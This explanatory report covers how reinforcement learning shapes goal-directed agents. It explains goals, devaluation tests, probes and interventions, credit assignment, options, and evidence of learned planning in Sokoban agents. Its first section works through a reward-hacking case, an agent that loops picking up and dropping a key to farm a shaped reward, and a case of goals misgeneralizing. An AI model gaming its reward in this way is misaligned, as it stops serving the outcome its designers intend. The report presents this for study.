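# How Reinforcement Learning Produces Agents That Pursue Goals Through Strategies

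## What does it mean for a trained agent to pursue an outcome?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from numerical scores for its actions, without being shown the right ones. The system tries different actions, and an algorithm adjusts it to earn higher scores. Engineers have used the method to train programs that play board games, robots that walk and language models that operate software. The field grew out of the psychology of animal learning and the mathematics of control, and it took words such as "goal" and "reward" from ordinary speech. Those words now have several technical meanings, and arguments about what a trained agent is pursuing often depend on which meaning the speaker intends.

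### The loop of observation, action and reward

The field's standard textbook, Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018), divides the world into an agent, which chooses actions, and an environment, which is everything else. Even a robot's motors and sensors belong to the environment, because the agent cannot change them at will, and so does whatever computes the reward. At each time step t, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, Aₜ. One step later, it receives the next observation and a reward, Rₜ₊₁, which is always a single number.

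Reinforcement learning has an agreed mathematical model of the environment, the Markov decision process, but not of the agent. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) criticizes this gap. This report therefore uses a loose definition of an agent as a system that observes an environment and chooses actions that change it.

A toy world illustrates the remaining terms. An episode is a single run from start to finish, after which the world resets. The agent begins each episode on a start square, one step from a prize worth 2. Taking the prize ends the episode. The agent can instead fetch a key, open a door with it and take the treasure behind the door. These three actions take one step each. The first two earn nothing, and the third earns 10 and ends the episode.

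The *state* is everything about the present situation that affects what can happen next. In the treasure world, the state must include both the agent's position and whether it holds the key, because what can happen at the door depends on whether the agent has the key. An observation can omit part of the state. If the agent's camera doesn't show what the agent is carrying, the agent needs a memory to keep track of whether it has the key.

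A *policy* π gives the probability π(a|s) of choosing action a in state s. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, and training changes its weights, the numbers that determine how the network turns inputs into outputs.

The quantity that training tries to raise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + … = Σₖ γᵏRₜ₊ₖ₊₁, with k running from 0 upwards.

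The *discount factor* γ (gamma) lies between 0 and 1, and changing it can change the best behaviour even when the rewards stay the same. With γ = 0.9, the treasure, which arrives as the third reward, contributes 0.9² × 10 = 8.1 to the return from the start square, against 2 for the prize. With γ = 0.4, it contributes only 1.6, so the prize becomes the better choice. The switch comes at about γ = 0.45.

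*Value* is the return that one can expect from a state under a given policy:

v_π(s) = E_π[Gₜ | Sₜ = s],

where E_π stands for the average over everything that may happen while the agent follows π. The value of an action, q_π(s, a), is the same average when the agent takes action a first and follows π afterwards. Take γ = 0.9 and a policy that always goes for the treasure. The start square then has a value of 8.1, the state with the key in hand 9, and the state with the door open 10. If the policy tosses a coin at the start between prize and key, the start square is worth only (2 + 8.1)/2 = 5.05, although the world is the same. Fetching the key earns nothing in itself and is worth doing only for the sake of the state it leads to. A *strategy*, in the sense needed here, is a longer pattern of the same kind: behaviour over many steps whose early steps pay off only through later ones.

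### Four things called the agent's goal

Sutton and Barto equate the agent's goal with maximizing long-run reward, and they suggest that all goals can take this form, though this is contested. People use the word "goal" to mean at least four different things when they talk about trained agents.

The *intended goal* is what the designers want the agent to bring about, such as the recovery of the treasure. The *reward function* is the rule that assigns rewards, and it may not match the intended goal. Sutton and Barto give the example of a chess program rewarded for capturing pieces, which might find a way to capture them even if it loses the game. The same problem can arise in the treasure world. Suppose the designers add a reward of 3 each time the agent picks up the key, to help it learn, and the agent can also put the key down. With γ = 0.9, going straight for the treasure now returns 3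 + 8.1 = 11.1. Picking up and dropping the key forever returns 3 + 0.81 × 3 + 0.81² × 3 + … = 3/(1 − 0.81), or about 15.8, so an agent that maximizes this reward function never opens the door.

The *behavioural goal* is the outcome that best predicts what the agent does, including in situations it has not met before. It can differ from the reward function even when the reward function has no flaw. For example, if the treasure is in the north-east corner in every training episode, "go to the treasure" and "go to the north-east corner" earn the same reward. Moving the treasure shows which one the agent learned. The reward function cannot correct the agent after training, because the trained network acts without using it.

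A language model tested in a very similar world shows that a behavioural goal can be mixed. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B text maps of small mazes and asked it to reach a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the experimenters removed the door but left the key, which now served no purpose, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards it. When two equally short paths led to the goal and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key 67% of the time. The goal of reaching the square predicts most of this agent's behaviour, but a fuller description has to include a pull towards keys, which Arghal and colleagues tentatively attribute to associations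 from the model's training, such as the link between keys and progress in games.

A *represented goal* is a state inside the network that stands for an outcome and steers behaviour towards it. An agent may have a clear behavioural goal without a represented one. For example, an agent that looks up its move for each state of the treasure world in a table collects the treasure every time, but no entry in the table stands for treasure. A network might also have a represented goal that differs slightly from the treasure, such as "the shiny thing behind the door". As long as nothing else shines, it behaves the same way as an agent whose represented goal is the treasure.

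### Blocked routes and worthless outcomes

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) offers a criterion that connects behaviour with representation. On this account, a goal combines with knowledge of the world to guide action, so new knowledge changes what the agent does. A runner who wants to avoid injury and learns that stretching prevents it starts to stretch. Habits do not adjust to new knowledge in this way, because a familiar situation triggers them more or less automatically, whatever they now lead to.

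Two tests follow. The first blocks the usual means of reaching the outcome but leaves the outcome as desirable as before. *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?* gives the example of roadworks closing the usual road to work. *Goal-directed* commuters plan a new route, while habitual commuters take the old road anyway. In the treasure world, the experimenter blocks the corridor between the key and the door but leaves open a detour that is two steps longer. From the start, the treasure is then worth 0.9⁴ × 10, or about 6.6, which is still well above the value of the prize, so an agent pursuing the treasure should take the detour.

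The other test, which psychologists call outcome devaluation, leaves the route open but makes the outcome less valuable. If the treasure falls from 10 to 1, it is worth 0.81 from the start square, and the agent should take the prize instead. In both tests the first attempts matter most, because almost any learner will adjust after enough disappointing episodes.

Sutton and Barto recount an experiment that Adams and Dickinson published in 1981. Rats first learned to press a lever for sugar pellets. The experimenters then removed the lever, let the rats eat pellets freely, and injected some of them with a nausea-inducing drug until those rats refused the pellets. When the experimenters returned the lever, they disconnected it from the dispenser so that the rats could learn nothing new about pellets by pressing it. The injected rats pressed less from the start, although they had never fallen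 ill after pressing the lever. They seem to have combined two facts they learned separately, that the lever brings pellets and that pellets bring nausea, though not every psychologist accepts this reading. In 1982, Adams repeated the procedure with different amounts of training and found that the nausea treatment sharply reduced pressing in rats that had made 100 rewarded presses but had little effect on rats that had made 500.

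*Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* (Manusky, Green and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the pattern in mice and adds a version of the first test. The experimenters trained mice to press a lever for a flavoured drink, some for two days on the final reward schedule and others for seven. After drinking their fill of that flavour, the mice trained for two days pressed less for it, while those trained for seven pressed as much as before. The experimenters then reversed the lever's effect, so that the drink arrived by itself every 20 seconds and each press restarted the wait. The mice trained for seven days pressed more than the others and so got less to drink. Longer training with the reward had made their pressing less sensitive to its outcome.

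In a devaluation test, an artificial agent has to learn through its observations that the outcome has lost its value. For instance, the experimenter could add a sentence to a language model's instructions, or let an agent with a memory visit the treasure room. Changing the reward function after training usually tests nothing, because the training algorithm uses that function but the policy doesn't observe it.

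### What the tests leave open

An agent can fail either test because it lacks ability. If it cannot see the detour on its map, it will not take the detour, whatever its goal. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore scores agents against their own capabilities. A score of 0 means the agent performs no better than random. A score of 1 means it performs as well as full use of its capabilities would allow, so an agent of modest ability can score 1 on a task it often gets wrong.

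Passing the test is ambiguous too, because different mechanisms can produce the same moves. The blog post *Goal-directed = Model-based RL?* discusses Rohin Shah's example of two noughts-and-crosses players that play identically. One searches through possible continuations of the game, while the other looks up each position in a giant table of stored moves. A comment under the post adds the example of a maze-walker that keeps its right hand on the wall. It still finds the exit after the walls are rearranged, as long as they all connect, without using a map or predicting where a turn leads.

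An agent can also pass the devaluation test without looking ahead. It could store, for each action, a forecast of what it will end up collecting, and keep a separate list of what each item is worth. Its forecast for "fetch the key" is 0.81 treasures, after discounting, and its forecast for "take the prize" is one prize, worth 2. When the treasure's worth drops to 1, the agent multiplies, compares 0.81 with 2 and takes the prize at once. But if the treasure's worth is restored and the door is permanently blocked, the stored forecast is still 0.81 treasures, and the agent goes off to fetch a useless key. *Predictive representations* (2024), a review of such stored forecasts, explains that they carry over readily to new rewards but remain tied to the environment dynamics under which the agent learned them. The two tests measure different kinds of flexibility, and an agent can have one without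 the other.

This problem can arise even in laboratory tasks designed to avoid it. The two-step task is a choice experiment meant to separate model-based agents, which consult an explicit model of the environment, from model-free agents, which don't. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, simulated both kinds and found conditions in which model-free strategies look like model-based ones. Broad training makes a neural network even harder to test. If the training episodes already included every blocked corridor the experimenter can think of, the network may simply have learned a good response to each.

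### Activations, probes and interventions

To settle such questions, researchers have to examine the network's internals. A trained network's weights stay fixed while it runs, but its *activations*, the intermediate values it computes from a particular input, change with every new observation. If the network represents a goal, that goal should appear in its activations.

A *probe* is a simple classifier trained to read a given fact from a network's activations. To test whether a network encodes the treasure's position, an experimenter records its activations in many episodes, labels each recording "east" or "west", trains the probe on some of the recordings and tests it on the rest. Arghal and colleagues used probes to study their maze-walking language model. One probe, a small neural network, could identify the contents of about 70% of the map's cells. It recognized the goal cell as a goal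 83 to 99% of the time, though it tended to mark neighbouring cells as goals too. Another probe predicted the model's next move with 66% accuracy after the model had reasoned in text, compared with 25% for guessing.

Success of this kind shows that the information is present, but not that the network uses it. A good enough classifier could read the treasure's position from the raw pixels of the camera image, and an early layer may merely pass it along. An agent that always walks to the north-east corner could represent the treasure's position perfectly and never act on it. The classifier may also work out some of the information itself. In the maze study, a linear probe, the simplest kind, reached only 39% on maps where the small neural network reached 76%, so the facts were not available in a simple form. For the planned moves, Arghal and colleagues tested for this problem by trying decoders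 of several sizes. If the decoder had been solving the maze itself, the largest should have done best, and it did not.

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, either from behaviour or by looking inside a network. It criticizes a study that trained classifiers to distinguish networks trained on sparse rewards from those trained on dense ones, because the study used sparse reward as the label for goal-directedness. The objection is strong against any probe for goal-directedness in general, but much weaker against a probe for the treasure's location, since everyone can agree on where the treasure is.

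To find out whether an agent uses a piece of information, the experimenter has to change that information. In an *intervention*, the experimenter alters activations or weights and records how the agent's behaviour changes. In the treasure world, the experimenter would replace the activations that encode "treasure to the east" with those that encode "treasure to the west", keep the picture the same, and see which way the agent walks. They would also check that the agent can still open doors, because damage to the network could change its behaviour too.

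Intervening on an animal's brain can help decide between explanations that behaviour alone cannot separate. Rats that have received inescapable shocks later fail to escape shocks that they could escape. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) describes two explanations that fitted decades of behavioural data equally well: either the animals had learned that nothing they did mattered, or passivity is the default and the experience of control suppresses it. Under the second explanation, control would act through a region of the prefrontal cortex. Amat and colleagues silenced that region while rats ended their shocks by turning a wheel. The rats still learned to use the wheel, but a day later, in a new task, they were as passive as rats that had never had control. Only the second explanation predicts this result.

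The same kind of test gave a less clear result on the maze-walking language model. Arghal and colleagues took activations from runs in which the agent or the goal was elsewhere and copied them into the current run. At the places in the text where their probes had decoded the map, changing one layer at a time had no effect. The model's choices shifted only when they replaced activations in all layers at once, either at the part of the text that spells out the maze or just before the model names its move. The probes may have been picking up a by-product that doesn't affect the model's choices, or the network may hold the same information in many places, so that the unchanged copies outweigh an edit to one of them.

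## How does a reward at the end shape the steps that lead to it?

In the treasure world, the only reward on the long route comes with the third action, but a well-trained agent has to prefer the route's first action too. Working out which earlier actions deserve credit for a later reward is the problem of *credit assignment*. Some algorithms solve it by learning what each action is worth and then choosing the best one, while others adjust the policy directly.

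### Passing value back one step at a time

Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, learns what actions are worth. The agent keeps a table with an estimate Q(s, a) for every action in every state. The estimate stands for the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each step the agent changes one entry:

Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) ← Q(Sₜ, Aₜ) + α[Rₜ₊₁ + γ maxₐ Q(Sₜ₊₁, a) − Q(Sₜ, Aₜ)].

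The term in brackets is the prediction error, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, minus the old estimate. The learning rate α sets what fraction of this error is added to the old estimate. When an episode ends there is no next action, so the discounted value is zero.

Suppose α = 0.5, γ = 0.9 and every estimate starts at zero. If the agent takes the long route again and again, its estimates develop like this:

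| Pass | Fetch key | Open door | Take treasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.25 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.01 | 4.5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 2.53 | 6.19 | 9.38 |
| In the limit | 8.1 | 9 | 10 |

On the first pass, only the last action produces an error, and its estimate moves halfway to 10. On the second pass, opening the door leads to a state with an estimated value of 5, so the estimate for opening the door rises to 0.5 × 0.9 × 5 = 2.25. The key's estimate first rises on the third pass, but it doesn't exceed the prize's value of 2 until the fourth.

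The method is model-free, so the table does not record that keys open doors. The agent learns the three-step strategy because each action's estimate is updated from the estimate for the next action. This is slow on long routes. If it takes 70 actions to reach the reward, the first action's estimate would not change until the 70th pass. Practical systems learn faster by adding up the rewards from several steps before using an estimate, and by replaying stored experience.

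Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, proved that the estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 under certain conditions. The agent must keep trying every action in every state, and the learning rates must shrink slowly enough that their sum is infinite but fast enough that the sum of their squares is finite. A fixed rate of 0.5 doesn't shrink, but it works in the treasure world because the same action always has the same result. If a coin toss decided whether the treasure was worth 0 or 20, the estimates would never settle at that rate. The proof also assumes that the estimates are stored in a table. A neural network uses the same weights for all states, so correcting one estimate changes others, and the guarantee no longer holds. Engineers use networks anyway, because a table covering every possible screen of a video game would be impossibly large.

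The discount factor limits how many steps a strategy can take to reach a large reward and still be preferred to a smaller, quicker one. With γ = 0.4, the key's estimate rises only to 1.6, less than the prize of 2, so Q-learning teaches the agent to take the prize. With γ = 0.9, a treasure of 10 beats the prize as long as the route to it has no more than 16 steps. Many tasks need far more. In *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options*, Lintunen and Machado (2026) put the first key in the game Montezuma's Revenge at about 70 single actions from the start. A reward on the 70th step keeps 0.07% of its size at γ = 0.9, but half of it at γ = 0.99.

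### Finding the reward in the first place

The table describes an agent that took the long route four times, but an agent that always repeats its best-known action may never take it. If it happens to try the prize first, the prize's estimate rises to 1 while the key's stays at 0, so the agent chooses the prize in every later episode. Finding the treasure early doesn't solve this, because the key's estimate is still 0 after one or two passes. If the agent tried the prize even once at that point, it would never return to the long route.

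The simplest remedy is ε-greedy exploration, which *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu, Van Roy and colleagues, 2021) describes as part of a standard agent. The agent picks a random action with a small probability ε, and otherwise picks the action with the highest estimate. With ε = 0.1 and two actions at the start square, an agent that favours the prize still fetches the key in one episode out of 20. If it goes on to the treasure each time, it needs about 80 episodes to make the four passes.

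Random actions are much less useful when a task requires many correct ones in a row. If only one of two actions were right at each of 70 steps, an agent choosing at random would succeed about once in 10²¹ attempts. In *Going Beyond State-Reaching*, Bagaria, De Mello Koch and Konidaris (2026) use a test world much like the treasure world, in which the agent moves through rooms, picks up a key and unlocks a door. The agent receives a reward only when it completes the whole task, and they note that it is unlikely ever to do so by exploring at random.

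Many algorithms therefore give the agent a bonus for novelty. In a small world, the bonus can be 1/√N, where N counts how often the agent has taken that action in that state. It falls from 1 the first time to 0.1 the hundredth. In larger worlds, observations such as camera images rarely repeat exactly, so a neural network estimates the count. But novelty is a crude guide, because the bonus rewards anything unfamiliar, whether or not it is useful. Lu and colleagues point out that information in reinforcement learning is a means to reward, and that an agent has to weigh what it gives up to get information against the reward that information could bring.

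### Extra rewards along the way

Designers can also reward progress, which researchers call *reward shaping*. With a reward of 3 for picking up the key, the estimate for fetching it is 1.5 after the first pass and 2.25 after the second, so the estimate overtakes the prize two passes sooner than it would without that reward.

In harder tasks, shaping can determine whether an agent learns at all. In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) trained a simulated four-legged robot to walk to coloured squares in a given order by controlling eight joints. They gave it the direction of the shortest path and added a reward for moving fast in that direction. The trained robot completed 70 to 80% of its tasks.

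As the first section showed, however, with this bonus an agent that can put the key down earns the most reward by picking it up and dropping it over and over. To prevent this, designers can reward the agent for moving to a better position and penalize it for leaving. They give every state a number Φ, its potential, with Φ = 0 once the episode is over. A step from s to s′ then earns an extra reward of γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

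Let Φ be 3 when the agent holds the key and 0 otherwise. Picking up the key earns 0.9 × 3 = 2.7, and dropping it earns −3. The drop comes one step later, so its −3 is discounted to −2.7 and the loop earns nothing. On the way to the treasure, the extra rewards are 2.7, −0.3 and −3, which also sum to zero after discounting. The same cancellation happens on every route because each potential is added once and subtracted once, except that of the starting state, which is the same whatever the agent does. The extra rewards can therefore speed up learning without changing which policy is best.

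How much shaping rewards help depends on the potential Φ. If Φ were the true value of each state (8.1, 9 and 10 along the route), each correct step would earn 0 and taking the prize would earn −6.1 immediately. Credit assignment would be trivial, but a designer who knew those values would not need to train the agent.

### Adjusting the policy directly

Policy-gradient methods treat the average return J as a function of the policy's weights, θ, and move the weights in the direction that raises it. Klissarov, Bagaria and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Temporal Structure*, an overview of hierarchical reinforcement learning, give the theorem behind these methods:

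∂J/∂θ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ (∂π(a|s)/∂θ) q_π(s, a).

Here d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s, with later visits counting for less. For each action, the formula takes the effect of each weight on that action's probability and multiplies it by the action's value. No agent can sum over every state and action in a large world, but it can estimate the sum from its own behaviour, since ∂π/∂θ equals π times ∂log π/∂θ, and the agent already takes each action with probability π. The simplest algorithm of this kind, REINFORCE, has four steps:

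1. Run an episode, drawing each action at random according to the policy's probabilities.
2. For each time step t, compute the return Gₜ that followed.
3. Compute the gradient of log π(Aₜ|Sₜ), which is the direction in weight space that makes the action just taken likelier.
4. Move the weights in that direction by α times Gₜ. (Strictly there is a further factor of γᵗ, which many implementations leave out.)

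Suppose a single weight θ controls the choice at the start square, and the agent always goes on to the treasure once it has the key. The agent fetches the key with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−θ), so at θ = 0 it is equally likely to choose the key or the prize. The gradient of the log-probability is then 1 − p = 0.5 for the key and −p = −0.5 for the prize. An episode with the key returns 8.1 and raises θ by 4.05α, while an episode with the prize returns 2 and lowers θ by α. Both returns are positive, so each update makes the chosen action more likely. The update for the key is larger, so θ rises by 1.525α per episode on average.

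Subtracting a *baseline*, a number that doesn't depend on the action, from the return reduces this noise. A good choice is the value of the state, which is 5.05 at the start square for an agent that chooses each option with equal probability. Fetching the key then gives 8.1 − 5.05 = 3.05, and taking the prize gives 2 − 5.05 = −3.05. After these are multiplied by their gradients, both episodes increase θ by 1.525α. The average update is the same as before, but the two episodes no longer move θ in opposite directions. With α = 0.2, one episode of either kind raises the probability of fetching the key from 50% to about 58%. In realistic tasks, a baseline reduces the noise but doesn't eliminate it.

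Researchers call the difference between an action's value and the state's value the *advantage*:

A(s, a) = q_π(s, a) − v_π(s).

Many systems train a second network to estimate v. Kobayashi and colleagues instead subtract the average reward of a batch of episodes from each episode's reward and divide the result by the standard deviation, much as developers do when they train language models on outcome rewards. Every action in an episode then receives the same advantage, so a pointless detour on the way to the treasure becomes more likely along with the useful steps. Only comparing many episodes corrects this, because the detour also appears in episodes that fail. If every episode in a batch fails, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that batch.

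In REINFORCE, the reward only multiplies the change to the weights, and the direction of that change depends on what the network computed when it chose its actions. Suppose an agent walks to the key partly because its network detects the key's shape and partly because the network favors going east, where the key has always been. A successful episode strengthens both tendencies, each according to how strongly its weights affected the probability of the steps taken. Training reinforces whatever computation made the rewarded actions more likely. That computation might track the treasure or only the direction east. A later section discusses whether it could come to concern the reward itself.

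### Making each decision last longer

Credit assignment gets harder as more decisions separate an action from its reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning reduces the number of decisions by letting one decision cover many steps. The most common way to formalize this is the *option*. Klissarov and colleagues define an option by three parts: a start condition, which determines the states where the option is available; an internal policy, which chooses the individual actions; and a stopping condition, which gives the probability of ending in each state. In the treasure world, an option called "get the door open" could start whenever the door is shut, fetch the key, use it, and stop when the door is open.

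A higher-level policy chooses among options and single actions. In the simplest arrangement, it chooses again only when the current option stops. Q-learning needs only a small change. If an option lasts τ steps, the update uses the discounted rewards from those steps and multiplies the value of the state where the option ends by γ^τ instead of γ. With the door option, which lasts two steps, the first pass leaves the treasure's estimate at 5, and the second raises the option's estimate to 0.5 × 0.81 × 5 = 2.03, so the long route overtakes the prize on the second pass instead of the fourth.

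This calculation assumes that the agent already has a good option. Klissarov and colleagues describe a learned door-opening skill that fails on a stuck door, which the agent would have to push and jiggle. A fixed set of options may rule out the best policy, which single actions can always express. Discovering options can also take more experience than solving the task without them, so it is useful mainly when the agent can reuse them. The tutorial *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a similar tradeoff, in which ordinary methods fail on long tasks with rare rewards and hierarchical methods fail when their subgoals are bad or their skills are poorly trained.

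*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses agents that receive a reward of −1 per decision until they reach a goal, and finds that no single decision length is best at all distances. Longer decisions increase the difference in value between neighbouring positions far from the goal, but reduce it near the goal. With γ = 0.9, moving one step closer from 71 steps away raises the value by only 0.0006 if each decision covers one step, but by 0.05 if it covers ten. From two steps away, moving one step closer raises the value by 0.9 with one-step decisions and by about 0.1 with ten-step decisions.

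Language-model agents that write down subgoals as they work have a related difficulty. They may replan too early or keep a subgoal that no longer fits, according to *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents* (2026). The paper proposes a training method that penalizes both errors at the moment the agent decides whether to keep its subgoal, without changing the task reward.

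### Learning the subgoals

Much recent work tries to have the agent find its own subgoals. In the method of Bagaria and colleagues, when the agent sees something much newer than usual, such as a new room, the algorithm identifies which parts of the image account for the novelty and builds a detector for those parts alone. The detector determines when the new option stops and supplies the reward for training the option's internal policy. Because the detector ignores the rest of the image, the option is reusable. In all three test worlds, including Montezuma's Revenge, this agent outperformed one whose detectors had to match the entire screen. However, some of the subgoals were useless because their detectors responded to things outside the agent's control, such as moving enemies.

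Lintunen and Machado's agent, Wayfarer, faces the same problem. It looks for features of the game that change slowly, since these often mark places that are hard to reach, and trains options to push each feature up or down. But a countdown timer also changes slowly, so an option could collect reward for its ticking while doing nothing. Wayfarer therefore also trains its feature network to predict which action the agent took at an earlier screen, given that screen and a later one. A timer doesn't help with this prediction, so training favours features that the agent can influence.

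In tests on ten Atari games known for slow progress, Wayfarer's median score relative to human play after 100 million frames was 2.51 times as high with options as without them. The mean was only 1.21 times as high, so the benefit was uneven. In Montezuma's Revenge, a few options could replace the roughly 70 actions that lead to the first key. It is less clear how much of the gain came from better credit assignment. A variant that used options only to explore did about as well as the full agent in the games that are hardest to explore, though worse overall, but it also chose its random moves differently.

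Kobayashi and colleagues' main experiment separates exploration from credit assignment more cleanly. In one version, the agent moves on a 7-by-7 grid with eight coloured cells and four walls. It has 100 moves to step on 12 cells in a set order, and a wrong colour ends the episode. It receives a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and 0 otherwise. The experimenters first trained a network to predict the moves of expert agents on 16 shorter tasks built from four fixed pairs of colours. The 12-cell task uses the same pairs, but puts each one after a pair it never followed in the shorter tasks. When the network generated moves by itself, it completed the new task about once in a million attempts.

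The experimenters then froze this network and trained a second one to steer it by producing a code that alters the activations halfway through. At each step, a switch either keeps the current code or replaces it with a new one. They gave the second network no information about the pairs and trained it only to improve the prediction of the experts' moves while keeping its codes simple. Even so, the switch came to replace the code almost exactly when an expert moved on to its next pair. Finally, the experimenters used reinforcement learning to train a policy to choose the codes. The frozen network carried out each code until the switch ended it, and the policy then chose another. If each code covers one pair, the policy makes six decisions for the 12 cells.

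Across 30 runs, this method typically reached a high success rate. Reinforcement learning on single moves and three other alternatives failed to learn within a million episodes. One of those alternatives had no working switch and chose a new code at every move. Its success rate was relatively high at the start, so steering the activations had already helped it explore, but it could not learn from its successes. This suggests that longer decisions also helped with credit assignment.

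The subgoals in this experiment came from imitation. From the final reward, the agent learned only how to combine them. The network learned to predict the moves of experts who were already walking from one pair to the next, so the structure was in the data. Extracting that structure also depended on the order of training. When the experimenters trained both networks together, the switch usually operated only once, at the beginning of the sequence.

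## Can an agent learn to plan without being given a planner?

A network trained on reward might store a response for each kind of situation, much as a Q-learning table does. It might instead use *decision-time planning*, in which an agent chooses its next action by predicting and evaluating the results of later actions.

### Agents with built-in search

Some agents plan because their designers wrote a planner for them. DeepMind's AlphaZero (2018), which mastered chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, combines a neural network with a procedure called Monte Carlo tree search. The network outputs a policy, which gives a probability for each legal move, and a value, which predicts the result of the game. The search starts from the current position and repeatedly follows a line of moves to a new position, which the network evaluates. It visits moves more often if the policy gives them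 a high probability or if they have led to good values so far, and the program plays the most visited move. Training moves the policy's probabilities towards each move's share of the visits. If 600 of 800 visits went to a knight move, training pushes the probability of that move towards 0.75.

AlphaZero's search uses the game's rules to compute the position after each move. MuZero (2020) learns a model of the environment from experience and runs the same kind of search on that model. Other designs build a planner into the network's architecture. The project page *Interpreting planning in model-free RL* classifies all of these as explicit world models, because engineers introduced them to approximate how the environment behaves.

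A model-free agent has no built-in planner, but a large enough network could in principle learn to do something similar with its activations. To find out whether one has, researchers need a definition of planning that doesn't presuppose an explicit model. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, propose a three-part test. The agent must form plans, meaning sequences of possible future actions. It must evaluate those plans by predicting their consequences, and the plans must influence what it does. A player that looks up each move in a giant table fails the first part, however well it plays.

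### A box-pushing puzzle and a network with time to think

Most of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a small walled warehouse. The standard research levels have four boxes, four targets and a playable area of 8 by 8 squares. The player can't pull boxes, so a box pushed into a corner without a target is stuck there and the level becomes unsolvable. In a typical training set-up, the agent receives a reward of -0.1 for each step, +1 for pushing a box onto a target, -1 for pushing one off, and +10 for finishing the level.

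Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained a network on Sokoban using a policy-gradient method with a learned baseline, and gave it no planning structure. The network, a deep repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), has a memory laid out like the board. Each of the network's three layers stores 32 numbers for every square, forming 32 grids called *channels*. Small filters, called kernels, update the values at each square from those in the 3-by-3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The network runs all three layers three times before each action, with each run called a *tick*, and carries its memory over to the next step.

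After a billion steps of training, the DRC solved 99% of test levels. Of two networks with built-in planning structures, one that simulates possible futures solved 84%, and one that mimics a classical planning algorithm solved 56%. But an ordinary convolutional network without memory solved 92%, so a high solve rate is weak evidence that a network plans.

The effect of extra time is better evidence. Guez and colleagues argued that a planner should do better when it has longer to think, and their agent solved considerably more levels when it had extra time before its first move. Experimenters provide this time through *thinking steps*, in which they show the network the same board again and ignore the action it chooses. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained their own DRC and found that six thinking steps at the start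 raised its success rate by 4.7%. With more than 16 steps, the rate dropped slightly.

### Reading the plan and changing it

This behaviour could still come from complicated heuristics, so Bush and colleagues looked inside a DRC agent. They guessed that a plan would consist of facts about individual squares, and they picked two. The first is whether the agent will step onto the square again during the episode and, if so, from which direction it will next arrive. The second is whether the agent will push a box off the square and, if so, in which direction it will push the next one. Both facts depend on what the agent does later, so an observer can label the squares only after the episode ends.

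For each fact, they trained linear probes on 3,000 episodes. Each probe had only 160 parameters and received only the 32 numbers that one layer stores for the relevant square. These probes did far better than probes trained on the board itself, so they were not just solving the puzzle themselves. Including the surrounding squares barely helped, which suggests that the network stores its information about each square at that square's position in memory.

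When Bush and colleagues drew the probes' predictions on the board as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. In some examples, the network first formed a short route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. They take this as a sign that the agent evaluates its plans, though their evidence for this is a set of examples, without a measurement. In other examples, the network kept forming plans as the experimenters added and removed walls, a version of the blocked-route test in which they could see the plan.

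The plans also improve when the agent has more time to think. In 1,000 episodes, the experimenters kept the agent still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the arrows increasingly matched what the agent later did. Bush and colleagues also saved a copy of the network after every million steps of training, up to 50 million. The copies whose plans the probes could read well were the ones that solved more levels when given extra thinking time.

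To test whether the plans guide behaviour, the experimenters built levels with a short route and a long one. The agent normally takes the short one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction to those at the start of the long route. They counted a success only if the agent solved the level by the long route. In half of the levels the two routes were for the agent, and in the other half they were for a box. As a control, they repeated the procedure with vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

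| Layer changed | Agent's route, trained probe | Agent's route, random vector | Box's route, trained probe | Box's route, random vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Results for the random vectors varied widely, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points, so the first-layer result for box routes is the least certain. In the third layer, the gap is too large for this variation to matter.

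These levels were simple and handmade. In their 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues tried a more precise intervention on the hardest standard levels. When they changed the planned direction of a box, the agent pushed it that way in 49% of cases. In many of the failures, the push would have jammed the box. When they tried all three alternative directions and counted a success if any worked, the figure rose to 82.5%. Changing the agent's own planned direction succeeded much less often, at 7% and 21% on the same two measures. The plan for the boxes seems to come first, and the agent's walking mostly follows from it. The box plan also reaches far ahead, since the box probe could predict more than 90% of pushes 50 steps before they happened.

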